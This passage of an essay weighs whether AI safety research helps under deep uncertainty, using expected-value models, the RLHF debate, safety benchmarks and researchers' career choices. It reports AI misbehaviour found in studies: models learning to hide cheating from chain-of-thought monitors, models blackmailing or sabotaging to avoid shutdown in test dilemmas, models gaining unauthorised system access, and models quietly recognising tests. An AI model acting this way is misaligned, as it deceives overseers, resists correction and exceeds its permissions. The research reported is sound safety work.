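It also matters whether experts agree on how projects rank or only on which ones are worthwhile. Suppose one expert has a credence in scheming of 0.1 and another has a credence of 0.6. Both think that A, B and C are better than nothing, but the first thinks D is the best project and A the worst, while the second thinks the opposite. A survey limited to which projects are worthwhile would show agreement on three of the four, but it wouldn't help the funder choose among them. Averages could hide even the disagreement about whether D is worthwhile. The first expert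 values D at 7.1 and the second at −2.4, so its average is 2.35, which could be mistaken for mild approval from both.

The best evidence of robustness would come from people who disagree about the future and still favour the same action. In California, RAND's analysis helped win support for the water plan even among people who doubted climate change. Rethink Priorities collected the right kind of information for a similar test by asking about both theories of victory and intermediate goals. If people supported a goal whatever their theory of victory, that would be much stronger evidence of its robustness than a high average score.

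## Whether AI safety work is known to help

Much AI safety work is like project A in that most of its value depends on making a catastrophe less likely. Although the work is meant to reduce this risk, people who have spent years in the field disagree publicly about whether some of its best-known results did more good than harm.

### Two conditions

An action has outcome robustness if the change it aims at would make the world better. It has implementation robustness if it moves things in the intended direction and has no side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefit. DiGiovanni, who credits the distinction to Anni Leskelä, thinks an action has to meet both conditions under every reasonable way of filling in the details.

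The same two conditions apply when a doctor prescribes a drug for high blood pressure. Lower blood pressure has to be good for the patient, and the drug has to lower it without causing other serious harm, such as kidney damage. Medical trials can test both conditions, but nobody can run a trial to measure an action's effects on the long-term future.

An action's goal has to be good, and the action has to make that goal more likely. It's easy to establish one of these and overlook the other. Almost everyone agrees that preventing nuclear war would be good, but building more missiles to deter an attack might make war more likely. A well-run campaign might reliably spread its founder's values, but those values might be bad.

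### Four futures

In June 2025, DiGiovanni applied the two conditions to one kind of AI safety research. His model assumes that the future will soon settle into one of four lasting outcomes, and that the research matters only because it changes their probabilities:

- Rogue: AIs that have taken power from humans lock in their own values and start to settle space.
- Benevolent: fairly well-meaning humans lock in theirs and do the same.
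- Malevolent: fairly ill-meaning humans do.
- Other: anything else, such as a war that prevents anyone on Earth from settling space.

| Quantity | Range | Why DiGiovanni can't narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of Rogue | −0.02 to +0.01 | The research might work, but it might also speed up AI development or make companies complacent |
| Change in the chance of Benevolent | −0.005 to +0.01 | If AIs don't take power, well-meaning humans might |
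| Change in the chance of Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | The research might affect a race between AI developers that leads to war |
| Value of Rogue | 0 to 1 | This sets the scale |
| Value of Benevolent | 0.2 to 2 | Humans might reflect and cooperate more than AIs would, or less |
| Value of Malevolent | −0.5 to +0.1 | Some human motives are frightening |
| Value of Other | −0.2 to +1.5 | Alien civilisations might settle space instead, and do it better or worse |

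The four probabilities add up to 1, so their changes must add up to 0, and the change for Malevolent follows from the other three. The effect of the research is the sum of the four changes, each multiplied by the value of its outcome.

Suppose the research lowers the chance of Rogue by 2 percentage points. Benevolent gains 1 point, Other gains 0.9 and Malevolent gains 0.1. If the four outcomes are worth 0.7 (Rogue), 2 (Benevolent), 0 (Other) and −0.2 (Malevolent), the total is

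(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.009 × 0) + (0.001 × −0.2) = +0.0058.

If Benevolent is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the total is −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives three such pairs, all within his ranges:

| What differs within the pair | Better case | Total | Worse case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Benevolent | 2 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of Rogue | −0.005 | +0.0005 | +0.005 | −0.0045 |
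| Where 0.2 points taken from Rogue go | All to Benevolent | +0.0010 | One fifth to Benevolent, the rest to Other | −0.0003 |

The first pair concerns outcome robustness, and the other two concern implementation. In the second pair, the research backfires and makes a rogue AI more likely. In the third, the research makes a rogue AI less likely, as planned, but most of that probability shifts to a worse outcome.

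DiGiovanni says that he made up the numbers, but argues that narrower ranges or a single best guess would be even more arbitrary. He concludes that even trying to prevent an obviously bad event isn't better than doing nothing when we count all the consequences for everyone.

DiGiovanni presents the first pair as a test of whether Benevolent is better than Rogue, but the result also depends on the research's side effects. Even if Benevolent is worth 1, clearly more than Rogue's 0.7, the total is −0.0042, because only half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent. Nearly all the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing in this pair. Benevolent would have to be worth about 1.42, twice as much as Rogue, for the research to break even. So someone who is sure that benevolent humans would do better than rogue AIs can't conclude from that alone that the research helps.

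The model also lets the values vary independently, a simplification DiGiovanni acknowledges. This makes extreme combinations easier to reach. If most of the uncertainty is about whether settling space is good at all, the values of Rogue and Benevolent should rise and fall together, and the difference between them will vary less than either does alone. Thornley's point about waiting and acting applies here too, because the range of the difference is what matters.

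### Ten points one way and one point the other

DiGiovanni's simpler case, in which a project moves 10 points of probability from Rogue to Benevolent and 1 point from Rogue to Malevolent, grants that everyone agrees on how to rank the three. Suppose that replacing rogue AI with benevolent rule is a gain of 1 and replacing it with malevolent rule is a loss of 20. The total is

0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.1.

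Somebody who expects cruel rulers to spread suffering across space, and who gives suffering great weight, could think the loss is twenty times the size of the gain. But the ratio can also be large because the gain is small. This happens when benevolent rule is barely better than rogue AI, even if malevolent rule isn't unusually bad. For example, if Benevolent is 0.35, Rogue is 0.3 and Malevolent is −0.5, all within the ranges in the model, the gain is only 0.05 and the loss is 0.8, so the total is 0.005 − 0.008 = −0.003.

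Many people who work on AI safety would reject that last assumption. If Rogue is worth 0, Benevolent 1 and Malevolent −0.5, the same project is worth +0.095. The disagreement is then about how good a future run by AIs might be. Few people have studied that question, and no safety experiment will settle it.

A project can also do harm by drawing people away from other work. Project C, which improves security, is worth 3 whether or not models scheme. Suppose funding it persuades a second donor, who can't be consulted, to drop project D, the plan to hand safety research over to AI models. D is worth anything from −2.4 to 7.1, depending on the probability of scheming. The combined effect of funding C is then 3 minus the value of D, which ranges from −4.1 to 5.4. DiGiovanni points out that the combined effect can be negative even though D is not itself robustly good, because D might be very good.

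### Which ranges are defensible?

Greaves and MacAskill are much more confident. They think no reasonable representor includes a probability function on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. That rate comes to $100,000 per life, over thirty times Greaves's earlier figure for bed nets.

Counting future people makes it easy to see why somebody would think this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that $1 billion of safety work lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The work would then save a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives per $100. It would have to be 100,000 times less effective to save only 0.001 lives per $100, which is hard to believe if it helps at all.

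But suppose the same billion dollars might *raise* the chance of extinction by one in a million. The work would then lose 10 lives for every $100 spent. A huge future population multiplies harm as much as benefit, so its size doesn't help show that the work is positive. Greaves and MacAskill's claim therefore depends almost entirely on the work having positive expected value under every reasonable probability function.

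What would a funder have to believe to be sure of it? In DiGiovanni's model, three restrictions are enough, provided that the research affects the other outcomes only by moving probability out of Rogue:

1. Rogue is worth 0 and Benevolent at least 0.6.
2. The research lowers the chance of Rogue.
3. At least half of the probability it takes from Rogue goes to Benevolent.

Even if all the rest goes to Malevolent, valued at −0.5, each point taken from Rogue is worth at least 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The total is therefore positive whatever the size of the effect, and the funder doesn't need precise estimates.

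The first restriction seems reasonable to someone who expects a rogue AI to kill everyone and fill space with nothing of value, but it is harder to defend if AIs might have good lives of their own. It matters much less if we consider only the next few decades, since nearly every moral view counts the deaths of everyone now alive as a disaster. The third restriction is harder to justify than it looks, because safety research may have no effect on *which* humans end up controlling the AI.

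DiGiovanni's ranges need defending too. If a funder's range includes a rise of one percentage point in the chance of rogue AI, the funder should be able to describe how the research could cause it and why that is not too far-fetched to count. The harmful end of the range has to be large enough to matter compared with the helpful end, but its absolute size isn't important, because dividing all the changes in probability by a thousand would leave every sign the same. In a 2026 summary, DiGiovanni names Shulman, Adelstein and Carlsmith as defenders of mainstream work on existential risk, and says that somebody should spell out the case much more carefully. That request is fair, and it also applies to the case for DiGiovanni's ranges.

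The second restriction is the one on which there is some evidence, because people can look at what earlier safety work did.

### Did training from human feedback speed up AI?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to judge a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a step towards methods that would still work when people can no longer judge an AI's answers unaided. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained this way. Within about two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and some people in AI safety concluded that the research had mainly helped to start an AI race.

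In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) still thinks the work was good. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have built the basic solution and seen how it fails. Many of the more ambitious proposals use the same components, and people who never build anything tend to be bad judges of which plans are too complicated to work. He also thinks that other people would have developed RLHF soon anyway, since it becomes more useful as models improve.

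Long after publishing the essay, partly in reaction to readers' comments, Christiano added an estimate of how much his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI. He made a "wild" guess that it put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI over those years, but not among the top ten. He thought he might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

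Some of those readers had argued that the harm was large. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one of them guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. They attributed most of that effect to human feedback, which they saw as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier model. Others replied that ChatGPT succeeded largely because its chat window was free and convenient, and that training it on good written examples would have worked about as well as human feedback.

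The two sides later moved closer together. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. A defender of the research accepted that ChatGPT might have had an effect of that size, and guessed that without its release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic thought the money ChatGPT drew in would speed up AI development three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, and saw a small chance of a far larger effect on the race between companies.

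So people who disagreed strongly about whether the research was good did not differ wildly in their estimates of the delay. To judge the harm, they would also need to know how much losing a week of preparation raises the risk of a catastrophe. If, to use an invented figure, an extra year of preparation would lower that risk by one percentage point, then losing four weeks would raise it by about 0.08 points. The research would have done good overall if its other effects lowered the risk by more than that. No one in the exchange estimated those other effects in the same units.

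People also disagree about whether speeding AI up or holding it back does more harm. Christiano thinks that holding AI back by keeping it less useful would lead to faster and more abrupt progress later, once people realised what it could do. He expects most of the valuable safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He would rather the most expensive training runs cost $10 billion by then than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump in spending. A commenter replied that it would be better still to slow down and then not rush ahead.

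One critic argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing if other people would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. But developing a method a year earlier can matter a great deal even if it was bound to happen, and the harm from speeding up AI has to be weighed against the benefits. The argument is still a problem for anyone who defends the research as both valuable and inevitable, because the more likely others were to develop the method anyway, the smaller the benefits and costs of the researchers' work.

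For DiGiovanni's model, this is an example of safety research that plausibly did some harm, and people still disagree about its net effect several years later. It doesn't support a range in which the harm is many times the benefit. Christiano himself doesn't treat work on human feedback as good by default, and says new research of this kind needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

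### Safety scores that rise with capability

A funder could try to avoid the problem by paying only for progress on safety tests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined how far such tests measure anything separate from general ability. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then compared this score with the model's results on safety tests.

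Many of the safety results, including those on a popular test of truthfulness, closely followed the capability score. So a company could make its next model more capable in the usual way and advertise the higher safety scores as progress on safety. The pattern was different on other tests. On a test of dangerous knowledge, for instance, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more that would help somebody build a weapon.

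A correlation like this weakens the inference from a rising safety score to a safety benefit that would not have happened anyway. If ordinary progress would have raised the score just as much, the funder has paid for something that companies already had strong reasons to do, and may have sped it up. This doesn't mean that the research behind the test did harm, since a model that knows more may make fewer false statements, which benefits its users.

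Work that raises a safety score unrelated to capability can still make AI more profitable. A chatbot that no longer insults people might be no better at mathematics, but more companies will buy it. The test that Ren and colleagues recommend is good for filtering out weak evidence of progress, but it doesn't measure side effects outside the model.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against taking jobs at the leading AI companies, makes the broader accusation that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" (building ever larger and more capable models). Developers can use a test of dangerous abilities as a target for improving their products, and researchers who learn how a model works inside may also find ways to make it more efficient. Both are plausible ways for safety research to backfire, but the essay doesn't estimate how often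 they happen. It also praises some of the companies' safety research and supports more of it, all else being equal.

### A penalty that hid the problem

Human feedback and safety tests may have unwanted side effects. A safety measure can also fail at its intended purpose. This could happen if a company penalises a model for taking shortcuts (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended) and also applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before answering.

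In a hypothetical example, a model takes a shortcut on 50 tasks out of 100 before the penalty and discusses it openly on 40 of them. After the penalty, it still takes 50 shortcuts but discusses only 15, so the number it doesn't mention rises from 10 to 35. The penalty has made the model disclose fewer shortcuts without making it take fewer, but someone who counted only the disclosed ones would think it was working.

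In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often.

Critics of human feedback had a similar worry, that training a model to look good hides problems developers would otherwise notice. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without human feedback. That helps them learn about the problem in general, but it doesn't help a company that has already hidden the problem in the model it plans to release.

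There is no real dispute about the sign here. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. In a way this is encouraging, because researchers found by measurement that a safety technique could backfire. They could do so because they had a way to detect cheating that the model didn't mention. If they had only read the written reasoning, they might have thought the penalty had worked. A funder can reasonably be more confident about research whose failures would show up in this way than about research whose failures would look like success.

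### Should safety researchers leave the AI companies?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, published an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies. *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety teams there are not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio says he ignored warnings for years because he didn't want to believe his life's work could do harm.

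Bengio admits that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter says that LawZero and similar groups need people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. None of this makes him wrong, and it means that the people he is asking to leave would have somewhere else to work.

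Carlsmith (2025), who is nearly as worried as Bengio, makes the best case for working inside an AI company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he explains why he took a job helping to write the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

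Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. AI companies can do some things better than others can, such as setting an example of how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it, and supporting regulation. He thinks these outweigh the company's contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that he could be right to work there even if the company does harm overall, as long as his own work does good.

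Carlsmith takes several objections seriously. Too many safety researchers may already be in one place, their colleagues may gradually sway them, and the public may take their presence as an endorsement. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs its approval only to write about his work there. He also chose to accept shares in the company for the time being. Several readers criticised this because he would lose money if he helped persuade Anthropic to stop.

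One argument for staying is that insiders can raise the alarm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* replies that companies will keep the most important information for senior staff, that a person can usually blow the whistle only once, and that there may never be a clear moment that would convince the public. These are good reasons not to take a job just to become a whistleblower. But insiders can sometimes speak out and keep their jobs. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race, important staff who still worked there publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

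Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before that to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that governments won't be willing to slow AI down while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. He describes former colleagues who feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

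Not everyone sees a dilemma. In a comment on the post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, someone who helps run a job board wrote that working at one of these companies, even outside the safety teams, can be the best career step for some people.

How much the harm matters to one researcher's choice depends on whether the company would fill the vacancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice's work at the company lowers the risk by 3 units but also raises it by an unknown amount *c*, anywhere from 1 to 5, because it helps the company sell its models and keep competing. If she worked elsewhere, she would lower the risk by 1 unit.

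If nobody replaces Alice, staying is worth 3 − *c* and leaving is worth 1, so she should stay only if *c* is below 2. Since *c* could be anywhere from 1 to 5, she can't tell whether to stay. But suppose a less careful person would take her job, lower the risk by only 1, and help the company just as much. Leaving is then worth 1 − *c* from her replacement plus 1 from her new work, or 2 − *c*, so staying is better by 1 whatever *c* is.

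This reasoning keeps many of Benton's former colleagues in their jobs, and it may well be right for one person who is easy to replace. It fails if Alice would do much more good outside the company, or if her replacement would be just as careful. Bengio addressed his letter to all of these colleagues, and the reasoning also fails if many of them leave at once, because the company can't replace an entire safety team as easily as it can replace Alice.

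## Whether robustness is a good guide to alignment research

Nobody knows whether future models will scheme, so a researcher choosing a project might look for one that helps either way. Such a project is robust to uncertainty about scheming, but it may not be robustly good under cluelessness, which is a much broader kind of uncertainty.

### Doubt about scheming and doubt about everything

Someone unsure whether models will scheme can describe both possibilities in a sentence or two and say what evidence would help, and some of that evidence has started to arrive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn the numbers inside a language model into readable sentences. One copy of the model describes an internal state in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from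 the description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt state close to the original. The researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This isn't scheming, but a scheming model would benefit from the same ability, so the finding is relevant to anyone with a wide range of credences about scheming.

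Cluelessness is about an action's total consequences, for everyone and for all time. Take project C, the security work, which is worth 3 whether or not models scheme. Suppose that all its other effects are worth anything from −50 to +50. The total then ranges from −47 to +53, and that range would stay as wide even if the funder learned for certain whether models scheme.

Evidence about scheming is often poor too, but people can work on better tests. If aligned models pass a safety test 95% of the time and scheming models pass it 90% of the time, a pass lowers a credence in scheming only from 0.3 to 0.29. If a tool for reading internal states cut the scheming models' pass rate to 30%, a pass would lower the credence from 0.3 to 0.12. Nobody has suggested a tool that would give similarly strong evidence about a project's effects over the next million years.

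A project may also not look robust even when we consider only its near-term effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse by humans more likely. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a user who wants to build a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points but raises the chance of an equally bad misuse catastrophe by between 0.5 and 3 points. The project is robustly good if the only goal is to prevent takeover, but if the goal is to prevent both catastrophes, it could do anything from lowering the total risk by 1.5 points to raising it by 1 point.

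Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. They also recommend AI control (limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned) and, above all, better governance.

### What a researcher can conclude about a local goal

Suppose DiGiovanni is right that nobody can compare two actions by their total consequences. A researcher who wants to stop AI systems from taking power in the next twenty years can still ask which projects make a takeover less likely. They can run experiments to compare methods and switch to the one that works better. Similarly, a firefighter can know that foam works better than water on burning oil without knowing how the survivors' descendants will affect the world.

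This researcher can't conclude from "this project is the best way to prevent a takeover" that "this project does more good than bed nets, counting everything". They also can't justify the goal by appealing to the trillions of people who might live later, because that brings back all the effects they couldn't weigh. They need some other reason to care about preventing a takeover, and such reasons are easy to find. Most people would want to protect those alive today, and some researchers have promised an employer to work on the problem.

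This loss matters less to somebody already in the field, who mostly chooses between safety projects, than to a foundation that divides its money between AI safety, animal welfare and global health.

A researcher with a local goal still has to count side effects that bear on that goal. If a project improves the detection of scheming but also brings powerful AI forward by six months, both effects count, and people may disagree about which is larger. The goal also has to be something the researcher cares about for its own sake. Nobody cares in that way about lowering the rate of blackmail on a particular test, although it is easy to measure.

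### The break-even probability

With a local goal in place, the choice between two projects can be reduced to a short calculation. Write p for the probability that models scheme, s for a project's payoff if they do and n for its payoff if they don't. The project's expected value is

V = p × s + (1 − p) × n.

Plotted against p, this is a straight line. A generalist project has a nearly flat line, and a specialist has a steep one. Now take a project X that is better if models scheme and a project Y that is better if they don't. Their lines cross at the break-even probability,

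p* = (n_Y − n_X) ÷ [(n_Y − n_X) + (s_X − s_Y)].

The funder loses n_Y − n_X by choosing X if models turn out not to scheme, and s_X − s_Y by choosing Y if they do. For A (detecting scheming) and B (training models to report their mistakes), these losses are 6 and 10, so p* = 6/16 = 0.375.

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the two possible losses. If both projects achieve half of what their teams promise, the losses become 3 and 5 and the break-even probability is still 0.375. If only B falls short by half, the losses become 3 and 10, and the probability falls to about 0.23. So a funder who expects every team to exaggerate by the same factor doesn't need to know how large that factor is.

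The formula is most useful when the whole range of credences lies on one side of p*. A funder whose range is 0.4 to 0.6 should prefer A to B, and doesn't need to narrow the range first.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats p as a fact about the world that the research leaves alone. But much alignment research is an attempt to change it. Suppose a training method would lower the probability of scheming from 0.4 to 0.3, and a future with scheming models is worth 100 less than one without. The method is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, more than A or B is worth at these probabilities, yet it has no natural place in a table of payoffs because it moves probability from one column to the other. A more general formula compares two complete futures:

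V = [p₁ × S₁ + (1 − p₁) × N₁] − [p₀ × S₀ + (1 − p₀) × N₀].

S is the value of the whole future with scheming, and N is its value without scheming. The subscript is 1 if the project goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

The training method also changes what other projects are worth. When p falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the value of A falls from 4 to 3 and the value of B rises from 3.6 to 4.2. A funder who expects somebody else to pay for the training should therefore switch from A to B.

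Changing the probability of a good future is easy to confuse with learning about it. If project A catches a model scheming, everyone should raise their credence in scheming and expect a worse future, but the project hasn't done any harm.

The two scenarios also leave out cases such as a model that isn't scheming but still isn't safe. On 30 July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A configuration error in an outside firm's test environment let the models reach the internet, and Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do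 harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Adding this possibility can overturn the ranking. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for scheming, 0.3 for harmful zeal, and 0.4 for neither. Suppose also that if models are overzealous, A is worth nothing and B is worth 2. Then A and B are each worth 3 in expectation, and C is better than both if it is worth more than 3 in the new scenario. That seems plausible, since better security might well have prevented the July incidents. With only two scenarios, C was not the best project at any probability, and a mixture of A and B always beat it. The argument against C was correct, but it depended on the list of scenarios being complete.

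Finally, payoffs change as models improve. Suppose project A works by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this reduces A's payoff from 10 to 4, the break-even probability between A and B rises from 0.375 to 0.6, and a funder with a credence of 0.5 should switch from A to B despite having learned nothing new about scheming.

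Improvements in AI can also make a researcher's contribution less valuable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to correct ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. All ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could see whether a fix worked. Someone choosing a project today might reasonably prefer problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

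### What alignment training does outside its own tests

The payoffs in any such calculation also assume that a method that works in the laboratory will work elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started from the known failure of an earlier generation of Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Their three main tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

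The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. The researchers also tried examples in which the AI both behaves well and explains its ethical reasons. In another set, a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
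|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, but more of them | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods both look successful, but they gave different results when Kutasov and colleagues ran a broader automated audit of situations unlike the training examples. The advice-trained model did best in the audit, while training directly on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

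To find out why advice worked so well, the researchers removed steps one at a time from the process that produced the examples. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. The quality of the explanation seems to have mattered much more than the subject of the conversation.

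They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. When the training set was large enough, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

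This is good evidence for a practical sort of robustness. In this experiment, the more general method did as well as the specialised one on the original tests and better on others, and it used far less text. The two methods tied on blackmail, so the researchers could see the general method's advantage elsewhere only because they had kept some tests separate from the training.

The evidence is weaker on scheming. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, though its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed. This is a real concern because, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model didn't always mention that it thought it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits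 can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

Seven months later, Lindsey, who works on the same company's models, judged that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is largely compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. On a limited set of tests, mostly with mid-sized and small models, the most obvious kind of training generalised badly and some other kinds did better. Lindsey was describing how such training tends to turn out.

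Other results suggest that the effect of alignment training depends on details that are hard to foresee. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after training each on different documents about how it should behave, and the models could end up with different values. But the automated fixes that Chen and colleagues tested carried over to a test the agents had not used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether those fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

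A funder should therefore assign a separate probability to whether a method will generalise. Suppose project B is worth its full 6 if the training carries over to real use, and nothing otherwise. At even odds, B's expected value if models don't scheme is 3, and the break-even probability falls to 0.23. An experiment with held-out tests could therefore change the funder's choice as much as an experiment on scheming, and it is probably easier to run.

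### How two AI companies plan

AI companies have to make these choices across dozens of projects. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that even predicting the behaviour of AI systems in the near future is very difficult. It sorts the possibilities by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already nearly good enough, and the main dangers are things like misuse and lost jobs.
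- In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make such systems safe, so nobody should build them.

Anthropic described its plan as a "portfolio approach". Better training methods would do the most good in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, the company's job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and to raise the alarm. Research on finding faults in models would help in every scenario by showing whether a system was safe.

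Anthropic also recognised that the scenarios might be hard to tell apart, since the most pessimistic could look like the most optimistic until very powerful systems exist. This was one reason for its "big, risky bet" on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. It thought that distinguishing the two cases would be very difficult with interpretability and nearly impossible with other methods.

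In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) describes most current models as pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Both attitudes are reasonable if good behaviour today is weak evidence of how more capable systems will behave.

Google DeepMind takes a different approach. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, state what they assume about how AI will develop and what follows for their research:

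| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| AI abilities won't stop at the human level | People can't supervise the systems alone, so AI has to help |
| Very capable systems could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Methods should fit into current ways of training models and be quick to apply |
| AI may speed up AI research itself | AI may have to take on more of the safety work too |
| Abilities won't make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go in | Researchers can test their methods at each step and leave much more powerful systems for later |

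Under the plan, developers try to train an aligned model, and they also put monitoring and access controls around it in case the training fails. Unlike the training, the controls are robust to uncertainty about whether the model is scheming, because they treat it like an employee who might be working for somebody else.

Anthropic's plan covers more possibilities than DeepMind's, but it is harder to tell when it has gone wrong. If a model suddenly became far more capable without a matching increase in computing power or research, it would be clear that DeepMind's fourth assumption had failed and that its plan needed revision. This is close to what robust decision making requires, a statement of the conditions under which a plan fails. Shah and colleagues also say what they leave out, including new risks from superintelligence and harms that arise from competition between many people and AI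 systems without any one of them being at fault.

Anthropic has since moved some way in the same direction by publishing safety goals with target dates and stated levels of confidence. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it could do so by January 2027, and reported success in October. One goal reached early doesn't prove much, but after twenty or thirty goals outsiders could judge how far to trust the company's stated confidence.

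Both plans are meant to achieve a local goal, not to be best for the whole future. Cluelessness about everything else is therefore no objection to them as ways to achieve that goal.

### Judging the whole field

Neither company needs each of its projects to help in every scenario. Interpretability could fail completely and the rest of the portfolio would still be useful. The same is true of AI safety as a whole, so a project that looks reckless on its own may be a sensible part of the field's work.

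This is clearest when effort can be divided and has diminishing returns. Suppose the field has to put in four times the effort to double what A or B achieves, so half the effort achieves about 71% as much. The table shows the expected value of different ways of dividing the field's effort.

| Division of effort | p = 0.1 | p = 0.375 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 1 | 3.75 | 6 |
| All on B | 5.4 | 3.75 | 2.4 |
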